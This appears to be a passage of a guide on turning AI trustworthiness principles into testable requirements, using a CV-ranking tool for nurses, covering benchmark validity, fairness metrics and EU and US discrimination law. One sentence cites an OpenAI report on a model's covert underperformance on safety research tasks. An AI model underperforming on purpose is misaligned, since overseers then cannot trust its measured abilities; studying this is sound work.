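The provider could use the AI Act's binding requirements as its definition. It has to meet them anyway to launch the tool in the EU after the duties begin in December 2027. Mehrotra and colleagues add that companies often fund this sort of work only when they see it as compliance. But the definition would then omit whatever the Act omits, including human re-review and any test of whether a shortlist is fair.

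The broadest list might be the 14 properties in the crosswalk above, or Newman's 150. With either, the provider is less likely to miss something. But many of the properties have little to do with CVs, and the lists don't rank them by importance, so a conscientious team could spend as long on environmental well-being as on wrongful rejections.

To build its own list, the provider would ask what could go wrong, for whom, and which property would prevent it. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme and a European association, supports this approach. RAi UK reports that generic frameworks are often inadequate for specific uses, and that people still have to connect principles to measurable factors case by case. The weakness is that the provider writes the list and has a financial reason to overlook harms that are expensive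 to fix. Customers would also struggle to compare two tools if each provider had its own list.

For the ranking tool, the list built from harms is the best choice, as long as the provider uses the other two to check it. The AI Act supplies the minimum, so the provider can add to the legal requirements but not drop any. The crosswalk helps it find omissions and answer customers who ask about NIST or the OECD. The list might look like this:

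| What could go wrong | Who suffers | Property | Minimum in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores don't reflect ability to do the job, so strong candidates miss the cut | Applicants, employer | Validity | Article 15, on accuracy |
| Equally good candidates from one group rank lower | Applicants in that group | Fairness | Article 10, on bias in data; discrimination law |
| An unusual layout or hidden keywords change a CV's rank | Applicants, employer | Robustness and security | Article 15 |
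| A rejected applicant can't learn what happened or challenge it | Applicants | Transparency and explainability | Article 13, for the employer; notice, and an explanation on request, for the applicant |
| The recruiter follows a bad ranking | Applicants, employer | Human oversight | Article 14 |
| The tool infers an illness from a gap in a CV | Applicants | Privacy | Mostly data protection law |
| Nobody can reconstruct a decision or answer for it | Applicants, regulators | Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17, on documents, logs and quality management |

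For human oversight, the provider should go beyond what the Act requires and let rejected applicants have a person reconsider their CVs, an option the job seekers in the survey wanted.

The table leaves out physical safety, environmental well-being and democratic values. Ranking CVs seems unlikely to injure anyone, and ranking 400 of them probably uses a trivial amount of electricity, although a provider that scores millions might consider its electricity use significant. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend that developers explain why they chose particular properties and measures. If the provider also records its reasons for leaving a property out, an outsider can at least dispute them.

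The ranking tool is trustworthy if the provider and the employer can show, with evidence that others can check, that it keeps each harm in the table within a limit they set before testing. The provider can use this as its working definition for the kinds of job, the languages and the shortlist length stated in its instructions. Like ISO/IEC's definition, it requires verification, but it is based on harms rather than stakeholders' expectations. An applicant who expects no explanation for a rejection is still harmed if she can't challenge a mistake, so a tool that never explains anything would fail.

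Laux and colleagues could fairly reply that setting a limit on harm still means deciding how much risk is acceptable. A lot therefore depends on who sets the limits and how long a pass remains valid. RAi UK reports that involving end users and experts from the start makes systems considerably more trustworthy, but that developers seldom involve them meaningfully. A panel that included applicants might insist that the tool wrongly reject no more than 10% of qualified people, where the provider alone would have accepted 30%. The provider and the employer should also repeat the tests while the tool is in use. If it exceeds a limit, they should stop calling it trustworthy until they have fixed the problem, even if it passed every test the year before.

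## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

The provider and the employer have to set a limit on each harm before they test the ranking tool. To do that, they need to operationalise each property on their list, which means turning it into a measure, test conditions and a threshold. Seven steps are enough for most properties. Here they are as a form, with invented entries for a simple accuracy requirement:

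| Step | What to write down | Entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Who could suffer, and how | Strong applicants miss the cut, so no recruiter reads their CVs |
| 2. Property | What the word means for this use | Accuracy: the tool shortlists the people whom experienced recruiters would shortlist if they read every CV |
| 3. Measure | A procedure that gives a number or a yes/no answer | The share of a panel's 20 choices that are also in the tool's top 20 |
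| 4. Test conditions and data | What to test on, and in what setting | 25 past nursing vacancies with 400 English CVs each, none of them used to build the tool; three recruiters who can't see the scores |
| 5. Threshold | The pass mark, and the reason for it | At least 70%, after allowing for the margin of error, because one recruiter skimming the same CVs finds about 70% |
| 6. Who decides | Who sets the threshold, and who runs the test | Provider, employer and two applicants' representatives agree the threshold beforehand; someone outside the development team runs the test |
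| 7. Next test | A date, and the events that bring it forward | Every six months; after any change to the scoring; before use for another occupation or language |

The harm comes first because a team that starts with the measure tends to pick one it already has data for. The provider probably has years of records of which CVs recruiters opened, and could easily test how well the tool predicts those choices. A good result would show that the tool imitates busy recruiters, who may have missed the same strong applicants as the tool.

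The margin of error depends on the number of vacancies in step 4. It is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the panel's choices that the tool finds and n is the number of choices. With one vacancy, n is 20, and a tool that finds 70% on average could score anywhere from 50% to 90%. With 25 vacancies, n is 500 and the margin shrinks to about 4 percentage points, so the tool has to score about 74% before the whole margin lies above 70%. In practice the margin is probably somewhat wider, because the choices within one vacancy aren't independent. Two assessors using this form would agree that 73% fails, but without the rule about the margin, one of them might well pass it.

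The provider should also check the reason for the threshold. If applicants' representatives ask for 90%, the provider should have a second panel read some of the same CVs before anyone accepts that figure. If the two panels agree on only 80% of their choices, demanding 90% from a tool makes little sense, and the panel is a less reliable standard than it seemed.

This is expensive because the three recruiters on the panel each have to read 10,000 CVs, which at two minutes per CV would take about 1,000 hours in total. A provider will look for a cheaper measure, such as replacing the panel with a language model, and then has to check whether that measure still captures accuracy.

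### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property in its name. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea from the social sciences into the debate about fair algorithms. Nobody can observe a nurse's ability directly, so anyone measuring it has to infer it from things they can observe, such as qualifications or a panel's opinion. Each inference relies on assumptions, and the paper argues that many harms researchers attribute to unfair systems arise where those assumptions fail.

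A measure also has to be reliable, which here means that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. Testing more vacancies averages out the random errors, but if the panel consistently undervalues older nurses, a bigger test will only measure that bias more precisely.

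Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, each with its own question:

| Aspect | Question about the measure | Applied to the panel's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A tool that shortlists unlicensed nurses shouldn't get a high score |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant to the property, and only that? | A CV shows experience but little about how someone treats patients |
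| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the property that are already known to be valid? | The panel's choices should do better than other applicants in a good practical test |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | The panel may be rewarding polished writing |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in it? | The panel's choices should pass probation more often |
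| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the property? | Relevant experience should usually help |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Applicants may learn which phrases panels like and copy them |

The answers give a degree of validity, so a provider can't treat them as a pass-or-fail checklist. Agreement between measures is especially easy to overrate because the measures can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which would probably agree with other scores that also count arrests as crimes. Likewise, a panel of recruiters and a language model trained on recruiters' decisions might agree closely because they share the same biases.

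Content validity is hardest to establish for properties that people understand in different ways. For these properties, Jacobs and Wallach recommend stating which understanding the measure represents. They add that many disputes about fairness measures are really about values, and that the people affected find it harder to take part when experts argue in mathematical terms.

### Verification and validation

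The form's accuracy requirement is part of a specification, so a tool that meets it by scoring 74% has passed verification. The tool could still fail validation, which checks whether a system serves its intended use, if it is a poor way to hire nurses.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from US healthcare that shows the difference between verification and validation. Developers built models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care to represent need. A model like this could pass verification by predicting costs accurately. But Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The developers could have found the problem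 by comparing the predictions with patients' actual health, which is a form of validation.

A British benefits system had a similar fault. It added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so £1,000 salary payments on 30 March and 29 April could count as £2,000 in one month and reduce the benefit. The addition was correct, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have noticed the problem by checking whether the result changed when the month started on a different day.

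To validate the ranking tool, the employer could interview five randomly chosen applicants from the 380 below the cut for each vacancy, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. Over 40 similar vacancies, that would be 200 interviews. Suppose 30 of those applicants were as good as the people on the shortlist. That is 15%, or about 57 good applicants turned away per vacancy, too many for a 20-place shortlist however they were scored. The employer would then do better to lengthen the shortlist than to demand a more accurate tool. The provider can't find this out alone, because only the employer can hold the interviews.

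### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act to benchmarks

Attempts to make the AI Act testable have focused most on language models. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the whole Act into 18 technical requirements in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They grouped these under the principles in Recital 27, except accountability, which the recital doesn't define. They wrote no requirements for human oversight because they were testing models in isolation and judged that oversight concerns how people deploy a system.

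They then matched the requirements to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. INSAIT, the Bulgarian research institute that helped to develop COMPL-AI, counted 27 benchmarks in the suite at its launch. Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 of them on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Fairness was much worse, at 0.37 to 0.63. Those models are now long out of date, but the difficulties with the tests are still instructive:

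| Requirement | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Explainability | No benchmark, because no adequate tool existed to explain a language model's output or to measure how well someone had explained it |
| Corrigibility (here, how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | No benchmark, because it had no clear technical definition and depended on the rest of the system |
| Privacy | Every model scored 1, because the test couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of them |
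| Copyright | Almost perfect scores, from a test that covered only certain popular books |
| Interpretability | The tests covered only how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy |
| Suitability of training data | Not tested, because the researchers had no access to the data |

The privacy result is the most misleading, because a score of 1 looks like a pass but is better evidence about the benchmark than about the models. Corrigibility may not belong on the list. Guldimann and colleagues took it from Article 7, which sets out factors for deciding which uses count as high-risk and doesn't impose a duty on providers as Article 15 does. Anyone relying on a translation like this should check it against the article it came from.

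COMPL-AI also has no pass marks. Guldimann and colleagues explain that they can't judge compliance from scores until official standards exist, and the European standards on accuracy and robustness are still missing. They did conclude that none of the 12 models fully complied, but mainly because developers had disclosed too little about their training and data, which can be judged without a pass mark.

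ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt the *COMPL-AI* suite, and the new version's page lists 27 benchmarks under nine requirements. Nine of the benchmarks test capabilities such as mathematics and coding, two test fairness, and none is listed for privacy, copyright or explainability. The developers warn against comparing old and new scores, even on the same benchmark, because they changed how models give their answers. A provider that records only "passed the bias benchmark" will therefore find the result hard to interpret a year later.

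### How good are the benchmarks?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2020 and 2024, and narrowed them down with keywords and AI screening. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 articles, each presenting a benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each one.

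Many of the benchmarks were weak at the second step of the form. About a fifth didn't define what they measured, and 48% of the definitions given were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied partly on data that were easy to get. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most articles couldn't tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. 53% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

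When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are approximate. The review also leaves out tests that companies run privately. But it is fairly easy to see whether an article contains a statistical test, and 16% is low enough that a few mistakes would hardly matter.

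Two of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations would improve the form for the ranking tool. One is to guard against contamination, which occurs when a system's training data included the test material. The provider should keep some test CVs secret and replace them from time to time. The other is to study the errors, because the accuracy score alone does not show their cause. If most of the strong applicants the tool missed had used a two-column layout, for example, the fault lies in how it reads CVs.

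Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, set aside eight with technical problems, and checked whether benchmarks for the same property ranked the models in a similar order. For safety properties such as bias, they often didn't. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared property did. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to agree with one another whatever they were supposed to measure, which is a warning to the provider that wants to replace its panel with a language model.

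One of the bias benchmarks, BBQ, shows how this can happen. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. A second benchmark, DecodingTrust's fairness test, tracked general knowledge. COMPL-AI uses both, one for bias and the other for fairness, so a low score there could partly reflect something else. (BBQ also has a separate bias score, to which the finding doesn't apply.)

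The benchmarks could agree only weakly and still be good tests if bias is several different things, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge is possible. In that case, a single "bias" score is a poor basis for a requirement, and the provider should name in step 2 the kind of bias it means. The way testers frame a task can also affect a model's measured performance, as OpenAI reported for one model in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026).

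### What engineers test and what norms demand

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between two kinds of tool for assessing AI: ethical guidelines, which cover the whole subject but give no way to quantify it, and technical tools, which measure one aspect at a time. The newer COMPL-AI suite fits the description of technical tools fairly well, because it has many tests of capability and none of explainability.

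Developers struggled to comply with EU data protection law partly because they couldn't relate its demands to technical steps, according to the position paper *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025). Di Scala and colleagues expect the same to happen with the AI Act. They propose a shared vocabulary that describes what each component of a system does, such as "rank items", and links it to the properties it supports or harms. An engineer who changes the ranking tool's scoring would then see that the change could affect fairness. The vocabulary is only an initial design, and Di Scala and colleagues don't want anyone to treat it as approval of a system.

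A vocabulary would help with the first four steps of the form, but not with setting a threshold or choosing who sets it. Norms such as "appropriate accuracy" leave both entries blank, and an engineer who fills them in alone usually lacks the authority to do so.

### Models with no single intended use

The procedure assumes that a system has a definite use. A general-purpose language model can draft letters, write code or rank CVs, and Guldimann and colleagues note that some of its uses may be impossible to foresee. Its developer therefore can't list everyone it might harm, define accuracy for every task, or collect representative data for each one. The developer also can't validate the model in the strict sense, because it has no single use.

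The developer can still test for abilities and faults that matter in many settings, such as whether small changes in wording alter the answers, and publish the results with the test conditions. These results are useful for choosing a model, but they can't replace a test of the finished product. If the provider builds its ranking tool on a language model, even an excellent score on general knowledge is weak evidence that the tool will find good nurses among 400 CVs. The provider can complete the form because it has narrowed the model to one use. It should test the whole tool, including the instructions it gives the model and the software that reads the CVs.

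Testing is harder when an employer pastes 400 CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the tool. Nobody has chosen a measure or a threshold for that use, and the chatbot's developer may not know about it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose its developer didn't intend can become the provider. The employer would then have to do the testing, probably without the data or staff to do it well.

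## Setting and testing a fairness requirement

One harm on the provider's list is that the tool ranks candidates from one group below equally good candidates from another. To test for this, the provider must decide what to compare between groups. It could compare the share of people the tool selects, the share of qualified people it misses, or the share of its selections who turn out to be good. A tool can treat two groups equally on one of these measures and very unequally on another. This conflict is arithmetical, so improving the tool usually doesn't remove it.

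### Four measures and one example

Each applicant is either qualified or not, and the tool either selects them or doesn't. That gives four counts: true positives (TP, qualified and selected), false positives (FP, unqualified and selected), false negatives (FN, qualified and rejected) and true negatives (TN, unqualified and rejected). The usual fairness measures are ratios based on these counts. An assessor calculates them for each group and compares the results.

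| Measure | Formula | What it means if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | The same share of each group gets through |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Qualified applicants have the same chance in each group |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Unqualified applicants have the same chance in each group |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | A selected applicant is equally likely to be qualified, whatever the group |

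The false negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified applicants that the tool misses, is 1 − TPR.

Suppose a hospital group is recruiting nurses in bulk. It runs the ranking tool on 2,000 applicants, and recruiters read the CV of everyone who scores above a cut-off. The results are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
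| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of being selected in either group, and selected applicants from both groups are equally likely to be qualified. But applicants from group A are two and a half times as likely to be selected as those from group B, and unqualified applicants from group A are four times as likely to be selected as unqualified applicants from group B.

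Under the four-fifths guideline in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. This tool's ratio is 0.4. Even a tool that made no mistakes would have that ratio, because it would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. To reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, this tool would have to select 400 people from group B, at least 200 of whom would be unqualified.

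An assessor can also apply the guideline to the shortlist of 8 women and 12 men, chosen from 200 applicants of each sex. The selection rates are 4% for women and 6% for men, a ratio of 0.67, which is below four-fifths. But one shortlist of 20 is too small to pass or fail the tool on. If the tool ignored sex and the women were as strong as the men, chance alone would still produce 8 women or fewer about a quarter of the time. If the same split continued over 25 vacancies, the totals would be 200 women and 300 men, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times.

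### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the hospital example comes from the base rates, the shares of each group that are qualified (50% and 20%). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links them to the measures with a short identity. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p is qualified:

- The tool selects the qualified applicants it doesn't miss, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
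- TP is a share PPV of everyone selected, so the tool selects TP / PPV people, and FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- The group has (1 − p)N unqualified applicants, so FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Putting these together, N cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are identical. The ratio of their false positive rates then equals the ratio of their odds of being qualified, p/(1 − p), which are four times as high in group A. When base rates differ, a useful tool can have equal precision, false negative rates and false positive rates only if it never selects an unqualified applicant, because then both false positive rates are zero.

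The provider can choose to equalise something else, but another measure then becomes unequal. Each cell with two figures gives group A and then group B:

| What the provider equalises | Selected from A | Selected from B | TPR | FPR | Precision | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and precision | 400 qualified, 100 not | 160 qualified, 40 not | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 0.40 |
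| TPR and FPR | 400 qualified, 100 not | 160 qualified, 160 not | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 0.64 |
| Selection rates, with 700 selected in total | 350 qualified, none unqualified | 200 qualified, 150 not | 70%, 100% | 0%, 19% | 100%, 57% | 1.00 |

Equalising the error rates in this way is counterproductive, because the tool lets in 120 more unqualified people from group B and no more qualified ones. Improving the tool for group A until its false positive rate was also 5% would be better, but precision would then be 94% for group A and still 80% for group B. The figures for equal selection rates are the best case, and a real tool would make more mistakes.

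Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. Qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must unqualified people. Scores can meet all three conditions only if they predict perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even scores that nearly meet the conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for ranking.

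The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so the hospital group couldn't avoid its limits by going back to human recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a condition to give up.

Both papers respond to a dispute about American courts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring how likely defendants are to reoffend. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that the tool had equal precision, meaning that black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

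Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that each side was right about its own measure. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were about 1.04 and 0.64. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping precision equal, Northpointe would have had to eliminate false positives or make the tool miss a much larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

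### Who bears each error

In the COMPAS dispute, a false positive could mean a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended. In hiring, a false positive means interviewing someone who isn't qualified, and applicants are hurt by false negatives, which deny qualified people an interview. A provider of a hiring tool that focused on false positives, as in the COMPAS debate, would be focusing on the less harmful error.

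Requiring equal true positive rates directly protects qualified applicants, so this measure most closely matches the harm on the provider's list. However, it does not correct for differences in base rates. If group B has fewer qualified nurses because nursing schools turned its members away, a tool with equal true positive rates will pass that disadvantage on.

False positives mainly harm the employer, which wastes time on interviews. When places are limited, they also harm the qualified applicant who would otherwise have had the place. It is harder to say who is wronged when unqualified people in group B are mistakenly invited to interview less often than those in group A. But some of those mistaken invitations will lead to jobs, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue generally that comparable people should be treated comparably whatever their group.

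Precision matters to the recruiter first, but unequal precision can also hurt applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things in two groups, whoever uses the score has an incentive to treat the groups differently. If half of the people selected from group B were unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from group A, recruiters would soon learn to distrust everyone on group B's list, including the 160 good nurses.

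Selection rates are the easiest to calculate, because nobody has to decide who is qualified. Chouldechova considers equal rates well suited to employment and admissions, where people may want equal proportions or the law may require them. Equal rates are also a way to correct for past disadvantage. But qualified people in the other group miss out, 150 of them in the example. A tool could also have equal selection rates while choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B.

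The true positive rate is the best choice for the ranking tool's main requirement. But, like precision and the false positive rate, it relies on a record of who is qualified, and that record may be unfair.

### When the record is biased

Suppose the recruiters who judged the hospital's applicants undervalued foreign nursing diplomas, which are common in group B, and recorded only 200 of the group's 300 qualified applicants as qualified. The tool learned from similar judgements, so it selected 5% of the 100 overlooked nurses, the same rate as for the other applicants the recruiters had marked as unqualified. The audit shows a true positive rate of 80% for group B because the tool selected 160 of the 200 people recorded as qualified. With the 100 overlooked nurses included, the tool selected 165 of 300, so the real rate is 55%.

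Computer scientists call this label bias, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats it as one of the main kinds of data bias that an anti-discrimination check must cover. No formula that uses the labels can reveal it. Selection rates are calculated without the labels, so a low ratio between groups' rates can be a useful warning even when equal rates would be a poor pass mark. If the ratio is low, someone should examine the labels, for instance by asking a second panel with experience of foreign diplomas to judge the same CVs, which also checks construct validity.

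The measures also require different data. To calculate precision, the employer only has to follow up the people it selected. To calculate the true and false positive rates, it also has to know which of the people it rejected were qualified. It could learn this from the random interviews with people below the cut that would validate the tool's accuracy, if it recorded the results by group.

### Why EU discrimination law avoids a fixed number

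In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) explains the two main forms of discrimination in EU law. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute such as sex or ethnic origin. It doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and it can be lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. A ranking tool that marked down career gaps would probably put women at a disadvantage, and the employer would then have to justify the rule.

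Neither definition contains a threshold. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that this is deliberate. Courts decide case by case which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, and how large a gap is too large, an approach the paper calls "contextual equality". Their decisions can depend on the type of harm, whether a minority suffers it, and whether the gap reflects a wider injustice in the country. A provider that built a ratio of 0.8 into its software as the definition of fairness would be making decisions that belong to a judge.

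A provider, however, has to release its tool before any judge sees it, and needs a number to test it against. Wachter and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that unlimited flexibility favours would-be discriminators, who can pick whichever measure makes their system look best, a practice Meding calls "fairness hacking". People have also tended to notice discrimination because it was obvious, but an applicant whom software ranks 300th can't see how the other applicants fared.

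Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as baseline evidence for a court to interpret. It compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the selected, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. With the shortlist of 8 women and 12 men, women are 40% of the selected and about 51% of the rejected. Suppose that 100 of the 200 women and 150 of the 200 men who applied have a nursing licence, including everyone on the shortlist. Among licensed applicants, women are 40% of both the selected (8 of 20) and the rejected (92 of 230), so the disparity disappears.

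Deciding whether the licence is a fair basis for comparison still takes judgement. It plainly is for a nursing post, but for a hospital porter's post the same adjustment would hide the problem. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) argues that value judgements often stay implicit both in fairness measures and in the reasoning of the EU's top court. The provider should therefore record its reason for each condition it applies.

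The provider also has to decide which groups to compare. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool shortlists 8 younger women, 2 older women, 2 younger men and 8 older men. Women and men are shortlisted at the same rate, as are younger and older applicants, but an older woman is a quarter as likely to be shortlisted as an older man. Meding notes that EU courts may not recognise this "intersectional" discrimination as a separate form. The provider can still test for it, but the results are less certain because each subgroup is smaller.

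### Bias under the amended AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine training, validation and testing data for bias and to take "appropriate measures" against any they find. The Act doesn't define bias. Meding points out that, read strictly, these duties apply only to the data that go into a system, whereas nearly all established fairness measures assess its outputs. The Act explicitly addresses biased outputs only for systems that keep learning after release, because their outputs can become training data.

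On that reading, a provider could comply with Article 10 and sell a tool with a selection ratio of 0.4. Relying on Article 10 alone would be unwise, because Article 9 and ordinary discrimination law still apply, and the technical documentation must describe the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts".

Article 10 is more helpful on biased records because it requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The provider of the ranking tool would have to write down that it treats past recruiters' choices as a measure of qualification, and an assessor could then ask why.

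Testing for bias also requires knowing which group people belong to. Sex and age are fairly easy to record, but data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the EU AI Act used to contain a limited permission to use such data for detecting bias. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk, without requiring bias testing in these cases. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that deployers' actions can also cause bias. They also made the permission available before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers can prepare.

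The provider may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It has to restrict access, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also can't share the data with other parties. An employer that asked applicants about their ethnic origin under this permission therefore couldn't send the answers to the provider. It would have to run the comparison itself, perhaps with the provider's software, and return only the totals.

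A European standard on bias is being drafted, but it may let providers and deployers decide which biases it covers. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists the draft, prEN 18283, with a date of November 2026. The draft goes further than a strict reading of Article 10 because it covers bias from an algorithm's design as well as from data. But its scope is bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the specification for the ranking tool doesn't mention age, a provider might argue that the standard doesn't cover a gap between younger and older applicants. Meding warns that fairness standards can create a false sense of safety, and *Standardised bias?* questions whether it is feasible or legitimate to leave such matters to standards bodies.

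### The US retreat from disparate impact

US employment law has two theories of discrimination, summarised by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more harshly on a protected group, even if nobody intended that. The four-fifths guideline comes from disparate impact theory. Mondaq explains that under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must run a formal study to show that the procedure is job-related.

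Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning that theory. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, had interpreted that law unconstitutionally, including in the Uniform Guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the guidelines from its hiring rules. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them.

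The change goes beyond employment. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that an earlier Justice Department rule ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar step for schools in July.

None of this repeals the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the June opinion doesn't have the force of law and that they can still face liability. Husch Blackwell reports that former leaders of the enforcement agencies responded to the opinion by saying the Supreme Court has treated the two theories as compatible for many years. According to Hinckley Allen, many states are writing disparate impact into their own laws. New York City's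 audit law for hiring tools also uses ratios of selection rates.

A provider with American customers should therefore keep calculating the ratio. Ogletree Deakins notes that this calculation is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that data can also be evidence of intentional discrimination. The provider shouldn't fix a low ratio by giving each group its own cut-off score. In 1991, Congress prohibited separate cut-offs by race, sex, religion or national origin in employment tests.

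### Fairness benchmarks for language models

If the provider builds its tool on a language model, the model's published fairness scores may not predict how fair the tool will be. In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Kristian Lum, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues took three standard measures of how strongly a model associates occupations with men or women, and built matching measures for more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users, and preparing exercises for people learning English. The standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones, and choosing the least biased model by the standard tests was no better than choosing at random.

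Lum and colleagues didn't test hiring, so their study can't show how badly a given benchmark would mislead the provider of a ranking tool. But if the scores don't carry over from short answers to bedtime stories, the provider has little reason to expect them to carry over to ranking 400 CVs. Desai and colleagues found that one bias benchmark mostly tracks reasoning ability, which is another reason to doubt that the scores would carry over.

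### A requirement for the ranking tool

Here is the seven-step form for fairness between women and men, again with invented entries:

| Step | Entry for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Equally good applicants of one sex miss the cut more often |
| 2. Property | Fairness: a qualified applicant has the same chance of reaching the shortlist, whether a woman or a man |
| 3. Measure | The difference between the true positive rates for women and men; as an alarm, the ratio of their selection rates |
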